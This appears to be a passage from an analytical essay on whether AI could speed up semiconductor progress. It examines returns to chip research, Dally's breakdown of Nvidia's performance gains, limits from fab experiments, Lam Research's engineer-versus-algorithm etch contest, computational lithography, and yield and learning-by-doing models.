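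These totals are hard to reconcile. In TechSpot's figures, R&D spending by the top 20 companies grew by 17% in 2024. But TechInsights' *Americas' Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024) gives Intel's $16.0 billion as 16% of the 2023 total, which implies that the total was $100 billion and grew by only 3% the next year. The totals also cover only chip companies, while Davidson's series includes toolmakers. These problems matter less because cumulative spending changes slowly. If it was growing by 5.4% a year in 2014, these figures imply that it grew by a little under 5% after inflation in 2024.

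For output, Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gave the same figure in November 2026. Davidson uses continuously compounded rates, which makes 49% about 40% a year. Dividing this by the growth in spending gives an *r* of about 8.5, or 6.5 to 11 across the confidence interval.

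Three years is too short a period for this calculation. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The same method gives an *r* of about 1 for the first period and about 15 for the second. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so it delivers 37 times the performance per dollar. Over those nine years, growth was also about 40% a year.

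The gap between 5.2 and 8.5 probably comes more from differences in measurement than from any revival in research. Davidson's GPU data count ordinary arithmetic on 32-bit numbers (FP32). Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does the same, and notes that newer GPUs often support faster but less precise formats. Epoch multiplies each chip's peak operations by the number of bits in each operation, so its measure includes the performance of the specialised circuits that AI uses. Halving the number of bits and doubling the number of operations leaves Epoch's measure unchanged.

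Chip prices also depend on who is buying from whom. In the third quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 18 times the performance of a dollar spent on Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export rules. Google pays roughly what its manufacturing partners charge, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's high margin. FLOP per dollar can therefore change a great deal without any change in chip design or manufacturing.

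### How Nvidia's chips became a thousand times faster

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, made the best-known attempt to distinguish manufacturing gains from design gains. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the K20X of 2012 with the H100, from about ten years later. Peak performance on the arithmetic used to run AI models rose from 3.94 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations a second. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion.

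| Source of the gain | K20X to H100, 10 years | K20X to B200, 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Die size | – | 2× |
| Product of the factors | 1,000× | 4,800× |
| Measured gain | 1,015× | 5,076× |

The largest gain came from using shorter numbers. AI models can work with imprecise arithmetic, and on a 45 nm process an 8-bit multiplication takes about one-fifteenth of the energy of a 32-bit one. Complex instructions reduce the share of energy used to fetch and decode instructions. Fetching and decoding one instruction takes about 30 picojoules, 20 times as much as a simple 16-bit multiply-and-add. Newer GPUs have instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which reduces this overhead to about a sixth of the total. The doubling from sparsity, which means skipping multiplications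 by zero, applies only to models whose zeros follow a set pattern.

Process technology moved from 28 nm to 5 nm over the decade and contributed a factor of 2.5. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own account of the talk, Merritt confirms the figure and notes that, by contrast, engineers in the previous generation could mostly rely on smaller transistors to make chips faster. Under a rule called Dennard scaling, shrinking a transistor made it both run faster and use less power, until heat and other physical limits ended the pattern.

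The factors multiply to roughly the measured totals, but they are round numbers and the breakdown is approximate. By Dally's figures, performance rose 5,000-fold but energy efficiency only 1,250-fold, so the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X. The list has no factor for power.

The list covers only peak arithmetic, so it also omits memory. Reading a 32-bit word from external memory takes 640 picojoules, over 3,000 times the energy of an 8-bit multiplication, so faster memory can matter more to a working AI system than faster arithmetic. Memory bandwidth rose from 3.4 terabytes a second in the H100 to 8 in the B200. Some of that improvement came from manufacturing research at memory companies, which the factor of 2.5 leaves out.

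Packaging appears indirectly, as "die size". The B200 joins two silicon dies, each as large as a lithography machine can print, into one GPU. This doubles both the chip's performance and the silicon it uses, so by itself it adds little to FLOP per dollar.

The breakdown also helps to explain Epoch's recent figures. The H100 and the Blackwell chips use closely related processes, and Dally's process factor rises only from 2.5 to 3 between them, a gain of 20%. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, has 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar at 2025 prices. Process improvement accounts for perhaps a fifth of that gain, measured in doublings, so the high *r* of the past few years provides very little evidence about what fabs can do.

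### A return for process research alone

A 2.5-fold gain in ten years is growth of about 9% a year, as is Dally's later figure of a threefold gain in twelve years. Dividing this by the 5.4% growth in research spending gives process research an *r* of about 1.7. Multiplying *r* by the cognitive share of research gives 1.0 with Forethought's 60% and 1.2 with Davidson's 70%, at or just above the threshold of 1 for accelerating progress. Including Forethought's allowance for AI becoming smarter as well as more plentiful would double the product to between 2.0 and 2.4.

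Dally's factor of 2.5 probably understates what manufacturing contributed. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion on a chip about 45% larger, so density rose nearly eightfold. Ordinary FP32 performance rose about 17-fold between the two chips, without shorter numbers, block instructions or sparsity. A process factor of 2.5 leaves nearly sevenfold of that unexplained. More power and a larger chip account for part of it, but much of it must come from the extra circuits that a denser process made room for. Dally credits the gains from block instructions to the designers, but those instructions also need their own circuits, and Nvidia could not have fitted nearly as many of those circuits on a 28 nm chip.

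The changes in number format that appear in Dally's breakdown can't have inflated Davidson's estimate of 5.2, because Davidson's GPU series counts only FP32 performance. Measured in doublings, manufacturing probably accounts for a much larger share of the growth in that series than the 13% it accounts for in Dally's.

If process improvement is measured by density, an eightfold gain gives growth of about 20% a year and an *r* of 3.8. These figures err on the high side instead, because power limits how many transistors can switch at once, so chips can't always turn extra transistors into extra speed.

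Accounting for wafer prices lowers the estimate. Dally's figures are per chip, but *r* measures gains per dollar, and a 5 nm wafer costs several times as much as a 28 nm one. If the price of a wafer tripled, the eightfold gain in density becomes a 2.6-fold gain in transistors per dollar, and *r* is about 1.8. If the price rose fivefold, the gain is about 1.6-fold and *r* is 0.8. With a cognitive share of 65%, the process loop falls below the threshold once wafers become about 3.4 times as expensive.

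Whether wafer prices matter this much depends on the profit margin on chips. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025. At that price, a wafer that yields 40 working chips brings in more than $1 million, and a wafer price of $20,000 would be about 2% of that. While margins are so high, a denser process helps buyers even if it makes wafers far more expensive. If competition pushed chip prices down towards the cost of making them, expensive wafers would offset much more of that benefit.

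Process research is only part of the input, but its share of spending does not affect *r*, because *r* compares growth rates. Wafer fabrication and equipment together accounted for 22% of the industry's research spending in 2019, according to Varas and colleagues. The estimate changes only if process research grew faster or slower than the rest. If cumulative process research grew by 4% a year, Dally's factor gives an *r* of 2.3, and if it grew by 8%, an *r* of 1.1.

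Company accounts don't clearly show whether spending on process research has grown more slowly than spending on chip design. TechSpot reports that Nvidia, which designs chips, raised its research spending by 47% in 2024, to $12.5 billion, while TSMC, which manufactures them, raised its own by 8.8%, to $6.36 billion. This suggests slower growth in process research, but Intel and Samsung do both, and their research totals don't separate the two. The research budget of ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, has also grown much faster than TSMC's, so some process research may have moved to equipment makers.

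The table collects the results. The last column multiplies *r* by a cognitive share of 0.6 to 0.7 and leaves out Forethought's doubling.

| Measure of process improvement | Growth a year | Growth of research | Process-only r | r × cognitive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dally's factor of 2.5 | 9% | 5.4% | 1.7 | 1.0–1.2 |
| The same, slower process research | 9% | 4% | 2.3 | 1.4–1.6 |
| The same, faster process research | 9% | 8% | 1.1 | 0.7–0.8 |
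| Transistor density | 20% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Transistors per dollar, wafer price tripled | 10% | 5.4% | 1.8 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Transistors per dollar, wafer price up fivefold | 4% | 5.4% | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 35% | 6.8% | 5.1 | 3.1–3.6 |

The last row applies the method to the main series of Bloom and colleagues. For four decades, process research, with some help from larger chips, increased transistor counts at a return close to the 5.2 that the models use for everything. Transistors also became faster as their number grew, so FLOP per dollar improved even more. The returns in the rows above are lower partly because density has grown more slowly, and partly because each transistor costs more to make and adds less speed than it used to.

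A process-only *r* of 1 to 2 seems most reasonable, though values up to about 4 are possible for as long as buyers' prices have little to do with wafer costs. The cognitive share is the least well-supported number in the calculation, because both 0.6 and 0.7 are meant for research in general or for all chip research, and process research relies more on tools and test wafers than design does. With an *r* of 1.7, *r* times the cognitive share falls below 1 if that share is less than 59%.

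### Whether the combined return can last

A low return in manufacturing research need not hold back chip progress as a whole. Gains from design and process multiply, so their *r* values add if both kinds of research grow at the same pace. By Dally's measure, performance per chip grew by 69% a year, which corresponds to an *r* of nearly 13, and process contributed only 1.7 of that. Even if AI could not speed up process research, it could still speed up the other research that improves chips.

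The main argument for using a single figure for returns to chip research is that the industry has several ways to get more computing for its money, and it moves research to whichever gives the best results. When Dennard scaling ended, Nvidia turned to number formats and instructions, and performance kept rising. A 2012 forecast of GPU progress based only on the outlook for transistors would have been far too pessimistic. A forecast based on the whole industry's record accounts for such switches, even if nobody knows what the next one will be.

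Some evidence suggests that chips can still improve on existing manufacturing processes. Dally describes a small experimental chip that Nvidia's researchers made on TSMC's 5 nm process. It performs 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, while the H100, which Dally also lists as a 5 nm chip, performs 9. The comparison favors the test chip, which uses 4-bit numbers and a very low voltage and lacks most of what a full GPU needs, but the designers still found a large improvement without a new node.

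But several of the past gains can happen only once. Number formats have gone from 32 bits to 4, and can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit. Dally expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to bring another tenfold gain in efficiency. In the decade to the H100, improvements other than those in the manufacturing process multiplied performance 400-fold. At that pace, designers would achieve a tenfold gain in less than four years. AI designers might achieve it sooner, and progress would then depend more on manufacturing, where the return is lower.

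The fall in *r* from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 afterwards suggests the same thing, though its size depends on that single reading for 2008. Slower growth in research spending explains only some of the slowdown in FLOP per dollar. Davidson did not investigate how close current technology is to its limits. The Full Takeoff Model assumes a single gradual decline in *r* for all chip research, so it can't represent design gains running out while process research continues at its own slower pace.

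A new computing paradigm could make the returns rise again, and Davidson notes that progress might even be faster than under the present one. The historical *r* is a poor guide to how much research it would take to find one, because Moore's law relied on a single basic technology throughout the period that Bloom and colleagues studied. A replacement might draw on research across computing and electronics, where Davidson estimates spending at about $400 billion a year, five times the chip industry's own research budget at the time. It would also require fabs and toolmakers to do more process research.

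## Experiments on wafers and the computing around them

The estimates above multiply the return to process research by its cognitive share, which assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Forethought treats chip technology as "virtual" work and counts physical experiments only as a reason why AI will take longer to learn it, since an AI can't easily get automatic feedback on a task when checking the result requires an experiment. Automated researchers would still have to run experiments after AI has learned the job, but Forethought's list of delays in the chip technology loop doesn't include those experiments.

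### When AI runs short of equipment

The Cobb–Douglas equation in the *Takeoff speeds report* sets no limit on what thinking can achieve. The fiftieth doubling of AI labour helps as much as the first, even in a laboratory with a single etching tool. Economists also use a more general formula, known as CES for "constant elasticity of substitution":

I = (αK^ρ + (1−α)C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *K* is equipment, α is again its weight, and *C* is the cognitive labour that AI supplies once it does all the thinking. *K* and *C* both start at 1, so research input *I* also starts at 1. The parameter ρ controls how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into Cobb–Douglas, and the more negative ρ is, the harder replacement becomes. When ρ is negative, C^ρ shrinks towards zero as *C* grows, which leaves

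largest possible I = K × α^(1/ρ).

Fixed equipment therefore limits research, and only more equipment or better use of it can raise the limit. The table shows research input relative to its starting level when α is 0.3 and equipment is fixed.

| ρ | 10 times the AI labour | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 5.0 | 126 | No ceiling |
| −0.26 | 4.3 | 29 | About 100 |
| −0.5 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 11 |
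| −1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The choice of ρ matters fairly little when AI labour grows tenfold, which raises research input by a factor of between 2.7 and 5 in every row. When AI labour grows a thousandfold, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost 40.

The Full Takeoff Model's simulation uses the version with a ceiling. It uses CES functions to model hardware research, software research and the production of goods and services, according to Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*.

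Davidson's best guess of −0.5 for ρ applies to the bottleneck from cognitive tasks that AI can't yet do, not to equipment. When AI takes over half of the cognitive tasks, people can move to the other half, and the bottleneck disappears once AI can do them all. Automating these tasks frees no equipment, because equipment never did them. For equipment, Davidson offers a "wild guess" that unlimited AI with no extra capital would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. With α at 0.3, this implies a ρ of about −0.26, the second row of the table.

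Some outside evidence supports similar values. In a 2023 working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk estimated how well capital and labour replace each other in American research, measuring output by patent applications from 1968 to 2019. They found an elasticity of 0.7–0.8, which corresponds to a ρ between −0.43 and −0.25, and so to a ceiling between 17 and 123 times today's research input. However, the estimate covers research of all kinds and comes from a period when both inputs changed gradually, whereas AI would change one of them enormously.

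Growiec and colleagues also conclude that the capital needed to find ideas has become scarce, and that ideas themselves have not become harder to find. This conflicts with the interpretation of Bloom and colleagues, whose data underlie the models' value of *r*. If Growiec and colleagues are right about chips, adding researchers without adding tools would achieve less than the historical return suggests.

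A 100-fold speed-up is hard to reconcile with the pace of a fab. In Davidson's simple equations, with *r* at 5.2 and cumulative research growing by 5.4% a year, a 100-fold jump in annual research would double FLOP per dollar in about ten days. A test wafer started on the first day would come out of the fab 17 weeks later, when FLOP per dollar would already have risen about 200-fold. The full simulation gives slower growth because it allows for duplicated effort and physical limits. Chip designers might keep up that pace for a while, but a process team would have to make all its discoveries before seeing the result of its first full experiment. If the speed-up were capped at 3.3-fold, the first doubling would take about nine and a half months, enough time for two full runs.

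The ceiling also changes the test for accelerating progress, because each further increase in AI labour adds less to research. A feedback loop can therefore accelerate at first and then stop doing so. With *r* at 5.2 and fixed equipment, acceleration ends once AI labour has grown about 6,500-fold if ρ is −0.26, or 96-fold if ρ is −0.5. For process research alone, the return of 1.7 calculated from Dally's figures lowers these limits to less than sevenfold and less than threefold, respectively. On those numbers, limited equipment would end the process loop's acceleration very early, unless fabs kept adding test capacity.

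The physical capital share, α, also matters here, although it hardly affected the acceleration test in the Cobb–Douglas version. With ρ at −0.26, raising α from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the ceiling from about 100 to 7. Process development probably relies on equipment more than most research does, so a ceiling of 100 looks too high for this part of chipmaking even if Davidson's ρ is right.

### A learning cycle in calendar time

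Neither formula includes the time a team waits for a wafer to get through the fab. More tools let the team test more wafers at once, but they don't get each wafer through much sooner unless queues were causing the delay.

Suppose a run takes 17 weeks, the middle of the range Varas and colleagues give for advanced processes. Suppose also that engineers then need four weeks to measure the wafers, work out what went wrong and plan the next change, and that the project needs six such rounds, each depending on the one before. The four weeks and six rounds are illustrative.

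| Change | Calculation | Weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × (17 + 4) | 126 | 1.0× |
| Instant analysis | 6 × 17 | 102 | 1.2× |
| Half as many rounds, human analysis | 3 × (17 + 4) | 63 | 2.0× |
| Instant analysis and half as many rounds | 3 × 17 | 51 | 2.5× |
| Instant analysis, four of the six rounds replaced by three-week tests | 4 × 3 + 2 × 17 | 46 | 2.7× |
| Instant analysis and a single full run | 1 × 17 | 17 | 7.4× |

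Instant analysis alone saves less than six months out of nearly two and a half years. It would increase the pace by 29% with 14-week runs and by 20% with 20-week runs. It would double the pace only if analysis had previously taken as long as making the wafers.

Better judgement about what to try next speeds up progress much more than faster analysis does. Halving the number of rounds doubles the pace however long the analysis takes, because each round avoided saves the time in the fab as well as the analysis. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than an engineer but chooses the same experiments therefore belongs in the second row, while a slower one that chooses better experiments belongs in the third.

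The fifth row covers short-loop tests, in which engineers run only the few steps they want to study and measure the result immediately. A team trying to improve one etch, for example, doesn't need to build a whole chip. Process engineers already use these tests heavily, so AI would have to find new uses for them. Later steps might also damage a structure that looked good in a short loop, so some full runs are still necessary.

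Real projects don't take quite as long as the table suggests, because teams start new wafers while earlier ones are still in the fab and can give test wafers priority in the queues. But a batch started before the previous one finishes can't use the previous batch's results.

### More wafers at once

The other way to reduce the number of rounds is to test more variants in each. Suppose a team needs to find the temperature at which a process stops working, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it tests one temperature per round, it can halve the remaining range each time and finish in ten rounds. With nine evenly spaced temperatures per round, it narrows the range tenfold each time and finishes in three rounds, using 27 tests instead of ten. With 31 per round it needs two rounds and 62 tests, and to finish in a single round it needs 999 tests.

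Parallel experiments can therefore save a lot of calendar time, but the number of tests needed rises steeply as the number of rounds approaches one. It rises even more when several settings interact. Testing every combination of six settings with ten levels each in a single round would take a million runs.

In the CES formula, this approach uses up *K*, the equipment that sets the ceiling, and better judgement makes each unit of that equipment more productive. If AI learned twice as much from every wafer, the effect would be the same as doubling the supply of test wafers, and the ceiling would double. This is the best reason to doubt that a ceiling calculated from today's equipment will stay fixed. One experiment tried to measure something close to how much more AI could learn from each wafer.

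### Engineers against algorithms at Lam Research

Lam Research makes machines that etch patterns into wafers and deposit films on them. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that the company's researchers set up between process engineers and algorithms. The task was to find settings for one step, a plasma etch that cuts a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. Players chose the pressure, power, temperature and other settings, and received measurements and a cross-section image of the resulting hole.

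The whole contest took place in a simulator, which Lam had calibrated with data from real etches. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch of recipes another $1,000 for running the tool. Whoever reached the target shape at the lowest cost won. Guessing at random would succeed about once in 33,000 tries.

Six engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. They typically tried recipes in batches of four and nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time. All of them made quick progress at first, then struggled to meet all the requirements at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best engineer reached the target for $105,000.

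The algorithms used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. They started with 32 random recipes and no plasma physics built in, and they received the measurements but not the images. Kanarik and colleagues ran each of three algorithms 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the expert. They let one attempt continue past the expert's cost, and it reached the target only at a cost of $739,000.

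Combining the expert with an algorithm did much better. The expert worked on the problem for a while, then gave the algorithm the data and a narrower range of settings to search, and took no further part. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000, about half of what the expert spent alone. Handing over too early left the algorithm with too little guidance. When the expert handed over too late, the extra human experiments cost more than they were worth.

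Much of the expert's contribution came from narrowing the range. This raised the chance that a random recipe would work from 0.003% to 0.27%, a 90-fold improvement. The researchers estimated that random guessing within the narrower range would beat the expert's cost 13% of the time; the best algorithm did so 11% of the time when it searched the full range.

The contest supports the idea that thinking can replace experiments, up to a point. At the usual four recipes per batch, $105,000 pays for about 84 recipes, roughly 1/400 of the number random guessing would need. Senior engineers' costs were half those of junior engineers, and the combined method halved the cost again. The fourth row of the learning-cycle table assumes large savings like these.

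But the contest measured cost, and a cheaper search can take just as long. The expert's $105,000 corresponds to about 21 rounds of four recipes. The algorithms tried one recipe per round, at $2,000 each. If the expert handed over after spending $20,000, the combined method would have taken 20 rounds, four by the expert and 16 by the algorithm. That would have halved the cost but barely changed the number of rounds. An algorithm that proposed several recipes at a time could save time as well, but would probably use some extra wafers.

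The etch was also just one of hundreds of steps, nearly half of which use complex plasma processes, as Kanarik and colleagues note. Halving the cost of developing each recipe would be valuable to Lam and its customers, but it doesn't show how many full runs a chipmaker needs to get all the recipes working together.

### From the simulator to real equipment

Lam said it was bringing the lessons into its own development work, according to *AI for IC process technology development* (2023). Lam's announcement gave no figures for the time or money this saved on real tools.

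Chipmakers guard their process recipes closely, so public results are more likely to come from laboratory equipment. In 2026, *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* reported an experiment with a real deposition machine. The machine grew films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor used mainly in power electronics, by sputtering, which knocks atoms off a target so that they settle on a surface. A Bayesian optimizer chose the temperature, radio-frequency power and flows of argon and oxygen to minimize the Urbach energy, an optical measure of disorder in the film.

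The researchers used the results to derive a rule for growing good films, then tested whether a person could use it. An experimenter working without machine learning varied the temperature first, then the power, then each gas flow, keeping the best value at each stage. After 58 runs, the film's Urbach energy was 183 millielectronvolts, nearly as low as the optimizer's best.

The algorithm's search on real equipment produced knowledge that a person could apply, which is encouraging. But even this simple process, with four machine settings and one film, took an experimenter with a good strategy 58 runs. In a leading-edge fab, hundreds of such steps affect one another.

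Neither study is a good test of current AI agents. Lam's algorithms lost mainly because they started with no information about etching, and Kanarik and colleagues expected that building such knowledge into them would allow an earlier handover. An agent based on a language model has been trained on much of the published literature on plasma chemistry, can interpret a cross-section image and can explain its choice of recipes. Those explanations may matter because Kanarik and colleagues warn that engineers may find it hard to accept recipes they don't understand and may be tempted to step in. Such an agent would still lack the knowledge that companies keep to themselves, including failed recipes and how particular tools behave. Toolmakers and chipmakers could supply it from their own records.

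Experts' early advantage therefore seems likely to shrink or disappear. But each new measurement is expensive. Kanarik and colleagues call this a "little data" problem and expect it to persist even with better algorithms, because any model of the process needs new data close to the target, where the settings interact most strongly.

### Faster masks

Computational lithography is the clearest case of a large speed-up in work related to manufacturing. In March 2023, Nvidia introduced cuLitho, a software library that moves these calculations from CPUs to GPUs. The company said a mask that had taken two weeks to calculate could be ready overnight.

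A year later, Nvidia announced that TSMC and the design-software company Synopsys were putting cuLitho into production. In their tests, it ran 45 times faster for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60 times faster for conventional ones with straight edges. Nvidia also said that generative AI made the process about twice as fast again, by producing a nearly correct mask that conventional physics software then finalizes. Samsung, which has also adopted cuLitho, reported in 2025 that its calculations ran 20 times faster.

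Most of the gain therefore came from GPUs and from rewriting the software for them. For curved masks, the 45-fold gain is about five and a half doublings, and AI added one more. This still counts as feedback from chips to chipmaking, since better GPUs help fabs make the next generation. But it is not an example of AI doing the research, and modelling it as one would attribute to cognitive labour a gain that came mostly from computing hardware.

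Development time falls by much less than calculation time. If every round of process development needed a new mask, and all other work had to wait for the calculation, cutting the calculation from two weeks to a night would shorten a 19-week round to a little over 17 weeks, which is about 12% faster. Many rounds need no new mask, because a change in etching temperature or gas flow uses the same pattern. After the calculation, a mask shop still has to write, inspect and sometimes repair the mask. Nvidia's announcements covered computing time, cost and power, but gave no earlier date for any process node.

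Faster calculation might help more by making better masks practical. Curved mask patterns can print small features more reliably than straight-edged ones, but they take far more computing. If a fab can use them on more layers, it may get a working process after fewer attempts, or print a layer with one exposure instead of two. These gains would appear in yield and wafer cost, but would be hard to separate from the effects of other changes between nodes.

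### Whether simulation could replace wafers

If engineers could simulate an entire process accurately, the waiting times in the learning-cycle table would almost disappear. Process development would look more like chip design, because engineers could test a thousand variants overnight and send wafers through the fab only to confirm the result.

Those who expect this don't need to assume a perfect simulator, because one that could reliably reject bad ideas would already save many experiments. In Lam's contest, the expert's narrower range made a random recipe 90 times more likely to succeed, and a rough simulation that picked out the same range would have been just as useful. Gottscho's 2024 conference talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, made a similar point about the contest's own simulator, which was "not precisely predictive" but produced synthetic data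 that still helped to combine the strengths of engineers and machine learning.

Abundant AI labour could also supply the expert time needed to build simulations, which is one of the main obstacles to improving them. Someone has to write a model for each step, fit it to measurements and update it as the tools change. The 2026 review *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling* lists many attempts to automate parts of this work. Some combine physics-based simulators with machine learning, or use the simulators to generate training data. One uses computer vision to check simulations of fabrication, and another learns the effects of process variations and shows which ones matter. Measurements from each real wafer could then improve the simulator, so that the next round of experiments needed fewer wafers. On this view, the physics of atoms is well understood,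 so the remaining problems are computing power and measurement, and AI progress would help with both.

The usual reply is that the steps interact in ways that nobody has modelled. A slight change in the shape of a hole may do no harm until another machine fills it with metal 200 steps later. Small errors also add up. If a simulator predicted each step well enough 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get a whole 400-step process right 67% of the time, and a 1,400-step process, the upper end of the range in Varas and colleagues, only 25% of the time. A simulator that treated each step separately would do worse, because it would miss the interactions.

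Kanarik and colleagues used a simulator for Lam's contest partly because differences between real wafers, measurements and machines would have made the results hard to interpret. But a production process has to work despite those differences. To replace real wafers, a simulator would have to include the same differences, along with contamination and tool wear, and some defects appear only when a fab runs wafers in large numbers.

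The comparison with chip design is also weaker than it looks. Circuit simulators work well because a fab has already made and measured the transistors they describe. Process engineers are trying to create transistors that nobody has measured, sometimes using materials in new ways. A model fitted to the previous node is least reliable where the new node differs from it.

These objections are much stronger against eliminating wafers than against using fewer. Simulation seems most likely to replace early tests of single steps, where the physics is simplest and data are easiest to collect. Full runs would still be needed to find interactions between steps and confirm the final process. If the six rounds in the earlier example fell to one or two full runs, with instant analysis and the rest done in simulation, development would go about four to seven times faster. If that is the ceiling in the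 CES formula and α is 0.3, ρ is between about −0.6 and −0.9. This suggests that thinking replaces experiments less easily in process development than Davidson's 100-fold guess assumes for hardware research as a whole, though the comparison is loose because one figure measures calendar time and the other research input.

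## How fast fabs learn to raise yield

A process that has passed its tests in development still produces many defective chips on each production wafer. The engineers who raise its yield have much more data than a development team, because thousands of production wafers move through the line at once. Raising yield is therefore one of the more promising uses of AI in chipmaking, and manufacturers already claim results.

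### Where the models put yield

None of the models has a variable for yield, so its effects are included in FLOP per dollar and, in some models, in a delay. A fab that gets more working chips from each wafer spends less on each chip, which raises FLOP per dollar. Raising yield also takes up part of the time that the Full Takeoff Model and Forethought allow for new chips to arrive in volume. A modeller who let AI improve FLOP per dollar through yield, and also shortened the delay because production ramps had become faster, would count part of the gain twice.

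For AI chips, yield has only a small effect on FLOP per dollar at present prices. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and has room for 60 large chips. If yield rises from 44% to 67%, the fab gets about 40 working chips from it instead of 27, and the wafer cost of each falls from about $750 to $500, a saving of about 1% of the price of an H100. But the fab also has 50% more chips to sell, and chips are scarce. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, said cloud companies had told the firm that its silicon was their bottleneck. For now, better yield mostly increases the supply of AI chips rather than lowering their price. In that respect it is closer to Forethought's chip production loop, even though it requires no new fabs.

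### How much perfect yield would add

The simplest yield formula assumes that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random:

Y = exp(−A × D)

*Y* is the yield, *A* is the area of the chip in square centimetres, and *D* is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A chip works only if it has no fatal defects, so at a given defect density, larger chips have lower yields. Nvidia's H100 has an area of 8.14 cm². If *D* is 0.10, a chip of that size has 0.814 fatal defects on average, and the yield is exp(−0.814), or 44%. Halving *D* to 0.05 raises the yield to 67%.

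| Defects per cm² | Yield of an 8.14 cm² chip | Output compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | – |
| 0.10 | 44% | 2.3× |
| 0.05 | 67% | 1.5× |
| 0.025 | 82% | 1.2× |
| 0 | 100% | 1.2× |

A fab that starts at 44% yield can therefore multiply its output by at most 2.3 through better yield, and only once. Even if buyers received the whole gain as lower prices, it would equal about three years of growth at 28% a year, the rate Davidson measured for graphics processors. For a chip of 1 cm², perfect yield would raise output by only about a tenth.

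A fab with a worse process has more to gain. One starting at a defect density of 0.20 could raise its yield at most fivefold. But fabs improve past that early stage on every node without AI, and the next node starts with low yield again. AI could make yield rise faster or reach a higher level, which would raise the level of output, but yield improvements alone could not keep output growing year after year.

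Raising yield can add less to sales when companies already sell chips with faulty parts switched off. AI chips contain many copies of the same circuits, so a chip can lose one and still be useful. Suppose these circuits cover 70% of the 8.14 cm² chip, and the company accepts one defect among them but none elsewhere. At 0.10 defects per cm², it can then sell 70% of its chips instead of 44%. Perfect yield would multiply the number it can sell by 1.4, and halving the defect density would multiply it by 1.2.

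Real defects aren't entirely random either. PCB007 Magazine lists three other yield models, which account for clustered defects, more defects near the wafer's edge, or both. Several defects on the same chip ruin only that chip, so clustering raises yield for the same average density. A common formula for clustered defects, Y = 1 ÷ (1 + A × D), gives a yield of 55% at a density of 0.10, so yield could rise by at most a factor of 1.8.

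### Learning by doing

Fabs make a chip more cheaply as they gain experience with it, which economists call learning by doing. The usual formula is

unit cost ∝ E^(−b)

where *E* is experience, normally measured by cumulative output. Each doubling of *E* cuts the cost by the same percentage, known as the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−b). A *b* of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%.

Irwin and Klenow (1994) estimated that average for memory chips in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. They used quarterly shipments by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM chips. Their main estimates ranged from 10% to 27% across generations. Learning took the form of rising yield. As much as 90% of output could be faulty early in a product's life, and with experience that share could fall below 10%. A firm learned about three times as much from making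 another chip itself as from a rival making one. Little of the learning carried over to the next generation.

Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model of how the firms competed. Mistakes in that model could look like learning. They also had no data on research spending after a firm had started production, so their learning rate may include the results of research.

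Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) give a more recent estimate for foundries in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, based on 17,089 survey responses from chip designers about the wafers they bought between 2004 and 2019. Their preferred learning rate is 22%, close to the older figure for memory chips, but the estimate depends heavily on what counts as experience.

| Experience that counts | Learning rate |
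|---|---|
| A country's own output of the same technology | 4.5% |
| Its output of other technologies as well | 12.4% |
| Other countries' output of the same technology as well | 22.3% |

The survey gives each foundry's country but not its name, so the model treats each country as one manufacturer. In the version with all three kinds of experience, a manufacturer learns about 18% as much from a wafer made with another technology as from one made with the same technology. This suggests that foundries carry over more learning from node to node than memory makers did. Some of the improvement attributed to learning may come from better equipment, because foundries in different countries buy from the same toolmakers.

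Yield improvements can't sustain a constant learning rate forever. If yield alone cut costs by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, each doubling would multiply the yield by 1.25, and a fab at 44% would reach 100% when its cumulative output had grown about 12.5-fold. Further savings would have to come from elsewhere, such as cheaper materials or more wafers from each tool.

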